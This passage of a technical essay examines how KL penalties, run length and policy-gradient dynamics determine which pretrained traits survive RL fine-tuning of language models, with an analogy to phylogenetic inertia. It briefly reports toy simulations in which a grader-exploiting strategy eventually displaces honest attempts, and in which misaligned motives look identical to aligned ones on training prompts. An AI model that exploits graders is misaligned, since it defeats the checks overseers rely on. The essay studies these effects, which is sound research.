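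The slow rate already derived includes the effect of these empty groups. Averaged over many groups, the few mixed ones produce that rate, apart from a constant. But a real run has a limited number of groups, so it may never sample an answer that lacks a very common trait. If the trait appears in 99.99% of answers, 1,000 groups of eight contain an average of less than one answer without it.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the rare mixed groups more weight. If only the trait changes the reward, this standard deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a very large group, and dividing by it changes the rate from $c\,p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The units of time differ between methods, so rows can be compared only in the last column of this table.

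| Update | 99% to 50% | 70% to 30% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised exponential update | 4.6/c | 1.7/c | 2.7 |
| Plain policy gradient | 108/c | 7.2/c | 15 |
| Division by standard deviation, very large groups | 20 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Division by standard deviation, groups of eight | 44 | 3.8 | 11 |

If nothing else affects the reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, the amount by which the trait lowers reward, so a trait with c = 0.01 disappears as fast as one with c = 0.5. Suppose instead that each answer also earns one point if it is correct and none if it is wrong, and that half the answers are correct. For small c, the standard deviation is then about 0.5 however common the trait is, and the rate is close to $2c\,p(1-p)$. At c = 0.05, the trait takes about 1,080 units to fall from 99% to 50%, compared with 20 when nothing else affects the reward. A habit that slightly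 lowers reward therefore lasts much longer when the reward depends mostly on something else, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct.

### How the starting policy steers the result

Ordinary gradient updates can also change the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers, which the idealised update never does. When each answer has its own score, the gradient for that score is the answer's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two answers earn the same reward, the score of the more likely one therefore changes more.

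For example, suppose a policy gives answer A 30% of the time, an equally good answer B 10% of the time, and a worse answer 60% of the time. By the time plain policy gradient has cut the worse answer to 1%, A is at 95% and B at 4%. The idealised update would leave them at 74% and 25%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a mixture of fixed policies. Every policy that earns less than the best one eventually vanishes, and among policies tied for the best, any initial lead grows.

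A common trait can therefore become more common during RL even though it doesn't affect the reward, while a rarer trait that also doesn't affect the reward disappears. This weakens the earlier inference that if a habit grows during RL, the reward encourages it. If answers with equal reward start out equally likely, exact gradients keep them equally likely, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows for stylistic choices in a simple linear model. Training on random samples can still break the tie. In toy-model simulations that the research group Geodesic published on LessWrong, runs from the same balanced start ended with different answers dominant, depending on which answers the policy happened to sample first.

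Geodesic also simulated a choice between attempting a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, and exploiting a flaw in the grader, which always succeeds. When the exploit started rare, training first made honest attempts dominant, although they earned less reward. After many more steps, the exploit took over. So a strategy that earns less reward can survive a short run because it was more common at the start. These models have three options and one task, and Geodesic says they do not prove that the same effects occur in language models.

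### Prompts that training leaves out

A trait that appears only on prompts outside the training set does not reduce the reward. If training could adjust the model's behaviour on each prompt separately, the trait would stay exactly as frequent on those prompts as it was before reinforcement learning, however long the run and whatever the value of β. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so the trait's frequency after training depends on how the training generalises.

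The usual KL penalty offers little direct protection here, because programs compute it on the training prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard RL lost performance on earlier tasks. GRPO's penalty did not prevent the loss, and it made the new tasks harder to learn. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

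$$B\sqrt{K/2}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $K$ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies over whole answers to the old task's prompts. The same limit applies to a trait's frequency, if we count an answer as 1 when it shows the trait and 0 otherwise. When $K$ is 0.02 nats, the frequency can change by at most 10 percentage points. A small divergence on the training prompts guarantees nothing about the others unless the two sets are similar.

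In an artificial experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues showed how much behaviour can change on prompts left out of RL. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on transcripts in which two invented characters, Alice and Bob, were given multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. Alice answered the A questions and refused the B questions, while Bob did the opposite. After SFT, the model replied as each character about half the time. RL on A questions alone, with a reward for correct answers, then made it reply as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on B questions, which were the same questions with a different label, fell from 40% to zero.

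RL included no B questions, so refusing them never earned or lost reward. The refusals spread because the reward favoured Alice, a character who refused them. The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and for a version of the experiment that used two different sets of questions in place of the labels. It was less clear-cut when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in instead of their names.

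Another version used years as labels. The model had learned three policies, each with a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff and refused later ones. RL on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and RL on 2026 questions then made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because all three policies refused them, so no change in the balance between the policies could have raised it.

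SFT had given these models unusually distinct policies, and a model's natural habits may be less distinct. Still, pretraining probably influences how RL generalises in ordinary models too. Cruz, Pona and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that the policy after RL was more likely to rely on features that were easy to extract after pretraining. If the feature that triggers a habit is easy to distinguish from the features of the training prompts, RL may not change the habit.

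Rewards during training may not show whether behaviour from pretraining has survived. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an aligned and a misaligned motive produce the same behaviour on training prompts but different behaviour elsewhere. Three runs with different starting mixtures of the two motives had identical learning curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well on the other prompts.

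### *RL's Razor*

Most research on ordinary language models has studied how much of a model's existing abilities survives training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with RL that had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator.

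Six unrelated benchmarks measured forgetting in the language models, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. The robot policy was tested on opening and closing drawers. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, dozens of models were trained with each method and the best trade-offs compared. With RL, scores on these tests hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy but lowered those scores much more, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

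Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a toy task on which they could train many networks to convergence. A small network first learned to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could score perfectly. The best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing was its KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the digit task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, and networks trained with RL and SFT fell on the same curve. For the language models, such a curve explained 71%.

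The divergence in this result takes the starting policy as its first argument, the reverse of the order in an RL penalty. In the toy task, the divergence in the penalty's order was almost as predictive, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SFT on labels from what they call an oracle. Ordinary SFT in the toy task used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit. The oracle instead drew labels from the starting model's probabilities, restricted to the correct options and rescaled. These rescaled probabilities are the closest policy to the starting one that never makes a mistake. SFT on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than RL. In a separate test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the final policy,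 and that RL causes less of it because it usually ends closer to where it began. The oracle test was possible only in the toy task, where the closest perfect policy is easy to calculate.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the starting policy that always succeeds. The proof treats each update as refitting the policy to its own successful samples, either exactly or with errors that shrink quickly. Small gradient steps can behave differently. In the earlier example, the closest policy that never gives the worse answer would give A 75% of the time and B 25%, but plain policy gradient reaches 95% and 4% and continues until it gives only A. They acknowledge that a neural network may not converge exactly to the closest policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that policy gradient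 tends to stay close to the starting policy.

### *Retaining by Doing*

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently reached a similar conclusion and tested whether the KL penalty is the reason behaviours survive. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much each model lost on the other tasks. SFT on general knowledge raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that task by 11.1 points and lowered its scores on the others by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

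They then compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) to GRPO without one (β = 0). The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO but forgot just as little in most cases. That left on-policy data as the main explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the same when comparing four training methods on chemistry questions. The two methods that used on-policy data retained more, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

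To prevent severe forgetting, the training data must come from a recent version of the policy. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but when Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the updated model before each pass through the prompts, forgetting was mild or absent.

They were less convinced that KL divergence predicts forgetting, because the correlation across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. One Qwen model moved 3.0 nats during SFT on its own answers and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model moved 70.6 nats during GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples of the relevant task, so the comparison between tasks is rough, but given a gap this large, a single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting is unlikely to fit every task.

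Luo and colleagues found with their sequence of tasks that on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the starting policy produced. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that RL-type updates disturb old behaviour only by exponentially small amounts when old and new behaviour are well separated. But its target distribution includes the old behaviour, so the result does not apply to a habit that the reward opposes.

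### Retained skills and costly dispositions

The abilities that survived in these experiments did not lower reward. Knowing history does not lower a model's score on chemistry questions, so training does not discourage it. On-policy RL therefore seems good at keeping abilities that don't affect the reward, at least when the new task is not too different from what the model already does. This does not imply that RL keeps a habit that lowers reward.

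The theory behind *RL's Razor* concerns the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed. If a trait turns success into failure, none of those policies show it, so a converged run would remove it. A single trait can also change a lot even when the overall divergence is small. The smallest divergence that Chen and colleagues report for GRPO is 0.4 nats. If that figure is measured over whole answers, the limit used by Luo and colleagues still allows a trait's frequency to change by up to 45 percentage points.

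These experiments also measured a few dispositions. One benchmark in *RL's Razor* tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Chen and colleagues used two sets of prompts about safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as models moved further from their starting point during fine-tuning on mathematics problems, although larger models lost less. Dispositions can evidently erode along with skills. But the new tasks did not penalise being safe or truthful, so these side effects cannot show how well a disposition survives training with a reward that opposes it.

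A direct test would need to control both the trait's starting frequency and how much it lowers reward. Geodesic proposes controlling only the frequency, by fine-tuning models to show a trait that does not affect reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, in a chosen share of answers, and then measuring how often it appears after RL. Making the trait lower reward slightly and setting β to zero would test whether early stopping alone preserves it. If the simple model of plain policy gradient is right, a trait that starts at 99% should take about 15 times as long to fall to 50% as a trait that lowers reward by the same amount takes to fall from 70% to 30%.

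## Whether current training uses a penalty and stays short

A KL penalty or early stopping can preserve a trait that lowers reward, but published recipes differ widely in whether they use either. A penalty was standard when RL meant training on human preferences. Many recipes for reasoning models and agents that use software tools now have a very weak penalty or none, and some runs last thousands of steps.

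### What the reference model contains

When the reference is an SFT model, the penalty protects whatever SFT left of pretraining, along with anything SFT added. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a habit that SFT added. DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the same base model. R1-Zero went straight to RL, while R1 first went through SFT on worked solutions that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". A penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model would help preserve this habit, even though it came from the developers' examples and not from pretraining.

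In other recipes, the reference model may already reflect earlier RL. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialist models with RL in fields such as mathematics and programming, used their answers to train a single model, and then gave that model a final round of RL. If the reference was the model that round started from, which is the usual choice, the penalty also protected behaviours the specialists had learned through RL.

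Even a base model may have learned from more than ordinary text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without conversational formatting. The Qwen2.5 models answered all of them instead of continuing the text, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, answered least often. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. If so, some of a Qwen base model's habits come from training on question-answer pairs, much as habits from SFT do.

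### Renewing the reference

A frozen reference limits how far the policy can move in total. Some developers replace the reference with the current policy during training, so the limit moves with the policy. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, to give the policy room to explore without making training unstable.

Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the reference changes. The first round multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. The second applies the same factor again, and after $k$ rounds

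$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. At β = 0.1, a trait that starts at 99% and lowers reward by 0.2 falls to 93% in the first round, 64% in the second, 20% in the third and 3% in the fourth. The logged divergence may stay small throughout, because it resets to zero whenever the reference changes.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds, with β = 0.001. If every round had converged, the result would have been the same as training against a frozen reference with β at about 0.00004. The rounds almost certainly did not converge, since performance was still improving after 8,000 steps. The length of the run therefore probably affected which traits remained more than the penalty did.

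*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) renewed the reference less regularly, when test scores fell or stopped improving. It found that the penalty could come to dominate the training objective, so the policy almost stopped changing. Scores began to rise again after a renewal. But each renewal also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, and some coincided with new data or different settings, so the recovery can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

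### Coefficients in published recipes

In the first RL from human feedback on language models, β varied during training. Lambert describes in a 2026 lecture how the developers chose a target KL divergence and used a controller to reach it. The controller raised β, by at most 2% at a time, if the policy had moved too far, and lowered it if the policy had not moved far enough.

Developers later returned to small fixed coefficients (β). Open-instruct, an open-source training library, currently uses 0.05. DeepSeek used 0.001 for both R1-Zero and R1, as did *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) for a small open model, and NVIDIA used 0.0001. At the optimum with a frozen reference, a trait that starts at 99% falls to 50% if it lowers reward by 0.23 at β = 0.05, by 0.005 at β = 0.001, and by 0.0005 at β = 0.0001. With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards often makes the penalty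 weaker than β suggests. For example, a standard deviation of 0.5 halves the penalty relative to the reward.

Other recipes have no penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues argue that when a program checks the final answer, the penalty is not needed to guard against errors in a learned reward model. They add that dropping it saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

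These are reasonable arguments about how to get correct answers, but neither is about preserving other behaviour. A program that checks mathematics does not score a model's tone or the language it reasons in.

*Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits runs that start from a base model, but that a small penalty still helps when fine-tuning has already taught the starting model to reason. In NVIDIA's comparison, GRPO without a penalty soon lost much of the variety in its outputs, and a penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced that loss of variety. Even a penalty this small may have helped because it can preserve variety among equally rewarded answers, though it does almost nothing to preserve a habit that lowers reward.

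DeepSeek kept a penalty for V3.2 but found that different domains benefited from different strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none sometimes worked best. DeepSeek also corrected the gradient of the GRPO-style penalty. If a sampled token is 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the old formula pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999, and the corrected one with a weight of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek made the change to stabilise training, but it also means the penalty does much less to bring back a habit that training has nearly eliminated.

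Recipes without a KL penalty can still slow change. PPO and GRPO ignore further gains in a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, since the last round of sampling. *DAPO* notes that this hardly restricts a token at 90% but lets a token at 1% rise only to about 1.2% per round, so the rule favours what the model already does. At this limit, a token needs about 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50%. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28%, which reduces the number of rounds to about 16. Either delay is minor in a run of hundreds or thousands of rounds.

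### What changed with tool use

A model that uses tools may take dozens of turns to finish a task, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. According to Lambert, the penalty against a reference model is disappearing from recipes for such agents. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered reward, so they set β to zero.

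*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also sets β to zero, following *DAPO*, for agents that search for information. It reports that adding a penalty to an earlier recipe for such agents did not prevent training from collapsing. *DeepTool* (2026) likewise sets β to zero for a model that reasons with tools.

Tool use has made it more urgent to address a different kind of drift, between the policy being trained and the policy that generated its samples. Long tasks take a long time to generate, so the policy may have changed by the time an answer reaches training. The software that generates answers may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, the resulting instability grew once tasks exceeded ten turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore leave out samples on which the current policy and the sampling policy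 disagree too much.

These methods do little to preserve inherited behaviour. They compare the policy with a recent version of itself, which is like renewing the reference with every batch, so they limit how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. DeepSeek's version for V3.2 leaves out low-scoring answers that have already become much less likely since the model produced them. This limits how strongly one batch can suppress a behaviour, but the next batch can suppress it further.

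### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

Developers can also vary the penalty from token to token. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used RL to train it on eight-digit numbers. The model tended to treat the longer numbers as if they had seven digits. This habit came from its earlier training and lowered reward because it made the final answer wrong. A few "critical tokens" determined whether the model made the error, and its predictions were much less certain for these tokens than for the rest of its output.

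Their proposal multiplies each token's penalty by a measure of how certain the pretrained model was at that point:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{b}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction, $H_{\max}$ is the maximum possible entropy, and $b$ sets how strongly certainty affects the penalty. The full penalty applies when the prediction is completely certain ($H = 0$), and none applies when every next token is equally likely ($H = H_{\max}$).

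With the ordinary penalty, the probability of getting the critical tokens right often rose during RL and then fell back to its initial level. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model solved many more problems. This is unusually direct evidence that a KL penalty can restore an inherited error that lowers reward, although Vassoyan and colleagues say only that the penalty was the likely cause. The experiment used just one task and a model with 85 million parameters. The weighted penalty also wouldn't help with confident mistakes, as they acknowledge, because it is nearly as strong there as the ordinary one. The same would apply to traits that appear in almost every answer.

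### How long RL lasts

Developers report the length of RL in different units, so their runs are hard to compare. A training step for R1-Zero was one update on 512 answers, whereas each round of sampling in *DAPO* produced 8,192 answers and led to 16 updates.

| Recipe | RL starts from | β | Reported length of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | Base model | 0.001, reference renewed | 10,400 steps; 101,000 GPU-hours |
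| *Scaling Up RL* | Fine-tuned reasoning model | 0.0001, reference renewed | About 16,000 GPU-hours |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Model trained on specialists' answers | Varies by domain | Thousands of steps |
| Liu and colleagues | Base model | None | 27 hours on 8 GPUs |
| *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* | Base and instruction-tuned models | None | 205 to 410 steps |

The GPU-hours are not comparable either, because the models range from 1.5 billion parameters for NVIDIA's to 660 billion for R1-Zero. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its run, and a program could check most of them.

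*DeepSeek-V3.2* offers the best comparison with pretraining, reporting a compute budget for post-training that is more than 10% of the pretraining budget. This covers all of post-training, so the share for RL alone is smaller. Pretraining still took most of the compute, but a run of thousands of steps is hardly short when the question is whether behaviours from pretraining persist. In smaller experiments, pretraining and RL can take similar amounts of time. Each took several days for the one-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*.

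The amount of computation used in RL is also a poor measure of how much a trait changes, because most of it may go toward generating long answers to prompts that don't test the trait. A few hundred steps on prompts that test the trait could change it more than a thousand steps on mathematics.

Long runs produce changes that short ones miss. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait", which often marks a point where the model reconsiders its reasoning, was almost absent before step 4,000. It appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became much more common after step 8,000. A run of 1,000 steps, the maximum in *DeepTool*, would have ended long before this. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and answers immediately became much longer, so some of the increase in "wait" may be due to the extra room rather than the number of steps.

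Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "Wait", along with "Aha" and remarks about checking its work, before any RL. The long run turned "Wait" from an uncommon behaviour into a common one, presumably because it helped to earn reward. However, Liu and colleagues also found that answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

NVIDIA's run removed an inherited habit that lowered reward. The starting model nearly always put its final answer in a mathematical box, even when a logic puzzle required different tags, so it scored poorly on puzzles it could solve. After RL, it achieved high accuracy on the easier ones. Although the habit was common, it could lose the model most of the reward for a puzzle, and a β of 0.0001 was too small to preserve it. Training included the same types of puzzle, so the habit lowered reward throughout. The theory predicts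 that RL will remove a trait that lowers reward in situations that training often includes.

### How reasoning text drifts

RL can also erode inherited behaviour that developers would like to keep. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training on text in several languages, but RL can make the mixing worse. When DeepSeek tested this on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the model kept less and less consistently to one language as RL went on. Adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language kept language consistency stable. With this reward, the model did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at programming.

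R1-Zero mixed languages even though its training included a KL penalty. The penalty was too weak, or the reference model was renewed too often, to keep the reasoning in one language. The programming scores are weak evidence that keeping to one language lowers reward. If it does, even slightly, a β of 0.001 would do little to prevent mixing. DeepSeek rewarded language consistency directly when training R1, and still did so for V3.2. It also found that consistency held up better when it excluded very unlikely tokens from sampling and applied the same restriction during training.

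Lambert reports a run with no penalty (β = 0), in which an OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion parameters trained for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed, while its KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this a healthy run. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a gradual rise in divergence while its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained. Rising divergence alone doesn't show that a run had no penalty, because a policy with a small β drifts too, and it doesn't show which habits changed.

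### Models whose settings are unknown

The recipes with known settings come mainly from DeepSeek, NVIDIA, ByteDance and research groups that release their code. These recipes don't show what penalty OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind use for their proprietary models, or how long they train them. Without those settings, outsiders can't tell whether a penalty or a short run explains the habits they observe in these models.

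In March 2025, *DAPO* criticised OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's original report on R1 for leaving out key details of training. DeepSeek has since published R1's KL coefficient, the schedule for updating its reference model and the length of its RL stages. Without those details, readers could have wrongly attributed R1-Zero's language mixing to training without a KL penalty.

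## The comparison with phylogenetic inertia in biology

Evolution also preserves traits that present conditions don't favour, which biologists call phylogenetic inertia. One example is the blind spot in the eyes of all vertebrates. Their retinal nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light, so the fibres must pass back through the retina to reach the brain, and the eye detects nothing at the point where they leave. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the light-detecting cells. Another example is the human body plan, much of which evolved in ancestors that walked on four legs and which is not the best structure for walking on two.

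Both examples resemble a pretraining habit that RL has not removed. Biologists can measure how long such traits last, but they have long disagreed about whether inertia explains anything, so the comparison provides both a method and some reasons for caution. Phylogenetic inertia is a much better analogy for short training than for a KL penalty.

### Three meanings of inertia

Blomberg and Garland (2002), in *Tempo and mode in evolution*, trace the modern concept to the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wrote about evolutionary inertia in 1944. Simpson meant that species adapt slowly to selection, so a trait lags behind an optimum that keeps moving. If the optimum stopped moving, the trait would eventually catch up.

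Other biologists use the term for a limit on the variation available to selection. *The Danaid Theory of Aging* explains that genomes change through small modifications and that every intermediate form has to be viable, so a lineage's history restricts which forms it can reach. No mammal can regenerate its body as a starfish can, for instance. The blind spot probably persists because moving the nerve fibres behind the retina would take many changes, few of which would help on their own. Selection might not remove it even with more time. The human body could fit either meaning of the term, since it may still be adapting to upright walking or may have run out of small improvements.

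In a third sense, inertia is only the tendency of closely related species to be more alike than distant ones. *Repeated evolution of camouflage in speciose desert rodents* uses the term this way and lists several causes, including a lack of genetic variation, constraints on development and a shared adaptive landscape, meaning that the same traits are advantageous to all the relatives. But relatives that share a landscape may all be perfectly adapted to it, with no trait lagging behind selection. Blomberg (2003) prefers to call the resemblance "phylogenetic signal", because biologists define inertia and constraint inconsistently.

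In language models, slow adaptation corresponds to training that stopped too soon, and a limit on variation corresponds to a policy that never samples a better answer. Resemblance corresponds to several models having the same habit, which is an observation that needs an explanation.

### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model

To measure slow adaptation, biologists use the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a model of random movement around an optimum. Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note..."*, write it as

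$$dy = -\alpha\,(y-\theta)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $y$ is a species' average value for some trait, such as leaf area, and θ is the optimum for its environment. In a short time $dt$, the trait moves towards the optimum by an amount proportional to the remaining distance, and α sets how fast. The last term adds random change, and σ sets its size. This term stands for genetic drift and all the selective pressures that the biologist hasn't measured.

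The random changes average to zero, so a trait that starts at $y_0$ follows, on average, the path

$$\bar y(t) = \theta + (y_0-\theta)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

The remaining distance halves whenever $e^{-\alpha t}$ reaches one half, which takes a time of

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha}$$

The phylogenetic half-life is the expected time for a trait to evolve halfway from its ancestral state to its optimum. It does not depend on how far the trait starts from the optimum, because a more distant trait evolves proportionally faster.

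*Trait divergence and trade‐offs among Brassicaceae species differing in elevational distribution* reports half-lives for traits of plants in the cabbage family. The half-life was about 25 million years for leaf area when the plants grew under regular heat, and about 1.5 million years for one measure of heat tolerance. If a lineage had moved to a new elevation 5 million years ago and the optima for both traits had changed at once, leaf area would have covered a fraction $1 - 2^{-5/25}$, or 13%, of the distance to its new optimum. Heat tolerance would have covered 90%, so the plants would be well adapted in heat tolerance but still poorly adapted in leaf area.

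Whether a half-life is long depends on the age of the lineage. Grabowski and colleagues consider inertia strong when the half-life is as long as the whole family tree, since even a species that entered a new environment at the root would have evolved only halfway to its new optimum by the present. A half-life of zero means immediate adaptation. If the half-life is infinite, nothing pulls the trait towards an optimum, and it changes at random.

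### RL as a young lineage

A short RL run resembles a lineage younger than its trait's half-life. If a habit has a half-life of 2,000 steps, a run of 400 steps takes it 13% of the way to the frequency that reward alone would produce, just as 5 million years did for leaf area. A run of 10,400 steps, the length of R1-Zero's, would take it 97% of the way. Whether a run is short depends on the habit's half-life. A trait that the training prompts never bring out has an α of zero and an infinite half-life, and only side effects of other changes will alter its frequency.

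Pienaar, Bartoszek and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetic comparative methods for studying adaptation*, explain that when a lineage has lived in several environments, the model's expected trait is a weighted average of the ancestral state and the optimum of each environment, with more weight on recent environments. If a lineage spends one half-life in each of two environments, the weights are a quarter for the ancestral state, a quarter for the first optimum and a half for the second. If we read these weights as the contributions of pretraining, SFT and RL to a final habit, SFT would contribute as much as pretraining in this example.

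The fit is only approximate, because a habit in a language model does not have a single half-life. In the idealised update described earlier, the frequency $p$ of a trait that lowers reward by $c$ changes at the rate $-c\,p(1-p)$. For a rare trait this is almost exactly $-c\,p$, which is the rate at which the mean of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process changes when α equals $c$ and the optimum is zero. A common trait changes more slowly relative to its frequency. The table shows how long each kind of training takes to halve a trait's frequency. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with an optimum of zero would have the same value in every row.

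| Starting frequency | Idealised update | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70/c | 101/c |
| 30% | 0.89/c | 5.4/c |
| 90% | 2.4/c | 14/c |
| 99% | 4.6/c | 108/c |

The columns use different units of time, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under plain policy gradient, very common and very rare traits both last about 20 times as long as a trait that starts at 30%. Anyone who reports a habit's half-life would also need to state its starting frequency and the algorithm.

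### A KL penalty is a lasting pull towards the ancestor

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model has no term that pulls a species back towards its ancestor. The ancestral state matters only as a starting point, and its influence fades. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies throughout training. To illustrate this, we can add a second pull to the model's equation, with strength κ, towards the ancestral value $y_0$.

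$$dy = -\alpha\,(y-\theta)\,dt - \kappa\,(y-y_0)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The average stops changing when the two pulls balance, which happens at

$$y_\infty = \frac{\alpha\theta + \kappa y_0}{\alpha+\kappa}$$

A trait that starts at 90%, and that reward alone would take to zero, settles at 30% if κ is half of α. The average never reaches θ, however long training continues. The extra pull also shortens the half-life to $\ln 2/(\alpha+\kappa)$, so the average settles sooner. A stronger penalty therefore makes a run converge faster, but to a result closer to where it started.

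A linear pull on the frequency is only a rough stand-in for a KL penalty. The trait's log-odds, $z$, give a more exact version. With the penalty, the idealised update multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward minus β times its log-ratio to the reference. If the trait lowers reward by c and makes no other difference, its log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -c - \beta\,(z-z_0)$$

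where $z_0$ is the log-odds under the reference model. The log-odds settle at $z_0 - c/\beta$, the penalised optimum derived earlier, with a half-life of $\ln 2/\beta$. The only pull in this equation is towards the reference model. Reward supplies a steady push with no end point, because it would always be slightly better for the trait to be rarer still.

Biologists sometimes find that the estimated optimum goes to infinity while α shrinks to zero. Pienaar and colleagues explain that the process then becomes a steady trend plus random movement, which they interpret as adaptation towards an optimum too distant to reach. RL without a penalty follows such a trend in log-odds.

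The next table follows a trait that starts at 90% and lowers reward by 0.2, with a step size of 0.01.

| Steps | No penalty | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 55% |

The two runs start out the same because the penalty has no effect until the policy moves away from the reference. After 500 steps they differ by 3 percentage points, which a small evaluation might miss. After a short run with a penalty, we therefore can't tell whether the trait survived because of the penalty or because the run was short.

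### A closer parallel in population genetics

Population genetics contains a formula with the same structure as the penalised optimum. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived the long-run distribution of genotypes in a finite population by treating evolution like a system in thermodynamics. Lässig (2007), in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics*, gives the result in a form that is easy to compare:

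$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(a)\,e^{2N F(a)}$$

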